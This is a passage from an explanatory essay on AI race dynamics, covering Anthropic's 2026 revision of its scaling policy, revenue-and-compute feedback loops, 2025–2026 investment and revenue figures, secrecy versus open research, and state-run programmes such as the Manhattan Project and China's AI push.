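Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 closely resembles the race model with public skill, in which the leader's caution depends on its lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

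Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make safety commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls this a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

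That argument suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, but it may still be right, because whether a pause makes the world safer depends on what rivals do during it. The revised policy also commits Anthropic to stricter safeguards in some situations where it can be confident its competitors have adopted them too. Conditional promises like this are one way out of the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, though each company needs a way to check on the others.

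Rivalry was only part of the explanation. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it wrote that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous because its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed them. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The highest level of security against theft of AI models is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies, according to a RAND report that Anthropic cited.

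Competition had earlier encouraged caution. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But companies can easily copy a policy while its strictest rules don't yet apply, so this is weak evidence of what they will do when caution means losing a lead. Anthropic could still stop after dropping the pledge, and it paused some of its own work that summer.

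### Revenue, chips and capability

Competition may matter most because it attracts money. Cunningham and colleagues apply their economic loop, in which AI raises output that pays for more chips and data, to single companies as well. More capable AI earns a company more revenue, which buys more computing power to make its AI more capable still. They consider it obvious that this is already happening.

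With this loop included, progress accelerates by itself when

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

In the research loop, AI finds better algorithms. In the training loop, revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, and in the experiment loop, it pays for computing power used in research. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.75, which is below 1, so it would fade on its own. Suppose also that a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.3%, that spending on chips rises in proportion, and that 1% more computing power for training raises capability by 1%. The training loop then adds 0.3. If the experiment loop adds 0.08, the total is 1.13. Because the total is above 1, progress accelerates, although no single loop could have sustained it.

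The model requires five elasticities that the simpler version doesn't, including how much each gain in capability adds to revenue, and nobody knows their real values. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loop out of the calculation that compared a 9% gain in research productivity with a 15% threshold, partly because larger loops work more slowly. Including it would have lowered the threshold.

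In Burtsev's basic model, by contrast, more spending speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvements amplify themselves. The two models are compatible because Burtsev assumes that spending doesn't rise when AI gets better. That fits a fixed government grant, but a company's revenue can grow as its AI improves. Competition for profit can therefore affect whether improvements amplify themselves, while an equally large fixed budget would only speed up progress.

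#### The money in 2026

The sums are already very large. The *Financial Times* counted spending on buildings and equipment by the four biggest American spenders, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's chief financial officer supplied the company's 2025 figure, according to Sherwood News. The later figure comes from unnamed sources quoted by Axios, and Anthropic's comes from a single unnamed source quoted by Reuters.

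| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | About $410 billion | Company results |
| Investment by the same four, 2026 | About $725 billion | Plans as of the first quarter |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Press report, unaudited |
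| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Press report, unaudited |

Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. It can be far higher than what a fast-growing company actually earned in the past twelve months. The September figure for OpenAI is especially uncertain, because reports in August had put the company's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion.

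If the latest figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four large companies plan to invest. The comparison is loose, since those four also build data centres for their own products and other customers, but it shows that AI sales don't yet pay for most of the construction. Profits from advertising, shopping and older cloud services help cover the difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, provide most of the laboratories' budgets.

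The loop can therefore run faster than sales alone would allow, because investors pay today for revenue that they expect in several years. It can also reverse faster. If a laboratory spends $60 billion a year, with $20 billion from customers and $40 billion from investors, it has to cut its spending by two thirds when the investors leave, even if it keeps every customer.

### When investors want their money back

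Investors were still putting large sums into AI companies in 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But shareholders in the companies that build the data centres had begun to object. SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet's share price fell in July when the company raised its investment plan for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Amazon still raised its plan to about $220 billion.

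OpenAI has also expected years of losses. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that the company planned to spend about $115 billion more cash than it took in by the end of 2029, including $17 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2027. Revenue has since grown quickly, so the forecast may be out of date, but costs may have grown too. If the forecast still holds, $30 billion of new money wouldn't cover the 2027 shortfall.

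Some of the money invested in AI also returns to the investors. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which pays both of them for computing power. Such deals let a young company grow before it has enough customers, but they make demand for chips look more secure than it is. If the young company runs short of money, its investors lose a customer and part of their investment at once.

Even willing investors can't raise their spending at this rate for long. The plans for 2026 are 77% above the 2025 total. If that growth continued each year, the four companies would spend over a tenth of today's American GDP (about $31 trillion) in 2029 and more than all of it in 2033. Cunningham and colleagues call this limit "run out of GDP". Cheaper chips would ease it, because the same money would buy more computing power. To remove it entirely, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster,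 which would require people and firms to use AI far more productively than they have so far.

Smaller obstacles matter more when revenue pays for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. If a cancelled data centre delays the sale of a model, it also delays the revenue that would fund the next one.

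### Secrets and repeated work

Rival companies waste effort because they hide what they learn. Suppose five laboratories each run 100 experiments, of which 60 are the same everywhere and 40 are unique to each laboratory. Together they run 500 experiments, but only 260 different ones. Some repetition is useful because it catches mistakes, but the laboratories can't compare their results if they keep them secret.

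Burtsev explores this trade-off with three hypothetical research scenarios. In one, secretive companies share very little; in another, an open community shares a lot but spends less; in the third, rival blocs spend more but pass on discoveries slowly. He chose all the numbers for illustration.

| Research world | Research effort | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
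| Secretive companies | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open community | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The blocs reach AGI first because they try harder. The open community then overtakes them and reaches superintelligence about ten months before they do, even though it puts in a third less research effort. None of its members could sustain the acceleration alone, but each benefits from what the others discover.

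The result depends on the guess that openness reduces effort by only a fifth. Nordhaus found that innovators keep about 2% of the value of what they create, and in an open community they might keep even less. If investors responded by cutting their spending by half or more, the secretive companies might progress faster. Real companies also fall between secrecy and openness, because staff change jobs, researchers publish some results and customers can copy a model's answers. Competition for profit probably speeds research up, though secrecy reduces the gain.

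### Could a state do it instead?

If capitalism drives AI progress, government programmes should be slower, but the historical evidence is mixed. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, without a profit motive. The American government knew roughly what it wanted, could pay for several methods at once and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Rivalry drove the project, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

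Governments have done worse where the right design was unclear. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent roughly $400 million over ten years from 1982 on computers built for logical reasoning. Ordinary commercial machines improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised ones. The Soviet Union designed some good computers but decided at the end of the 1960s to copy IBM's. Its factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they had a reason to avoid new equipment that might interrupt work. They also didn't face the pressure that Marx and Schumpeter described, because no competitor could put them out of business for refusing new equipment.

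China is the most important comparison today, but it isn't a clean test of an alternative to capitalism. Its government announced a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 it set up a chip investment fund worth about $47 billion. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure would reach up to $98 billion that year, including up to $56 billion from the government. Yet private companies built many of China's best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba makes most of its money from online shopping. These companies compete on price as fiercely as American companies do.

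The gap between the two countries doesn't measure the effect of capitalism either. The four American companies invested over four times as much in 2025 as the highest estimate for China, which suggests that private markets are very good at raising money for AI. But the United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese laboratories would be at a disadvantage under any economic system.

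These cases suggest that profit is one strong motive for building AI quickly, but fear of a foreign rival can replace it. Markets seem better than governments at trying many designs and at raising money when the pay-off is uncertain. A government may do nearly as well once the method is known and the main requirement is more chips. So if a financial crash ended private funding, states might continue the race using the data centres that investors had already paid for.
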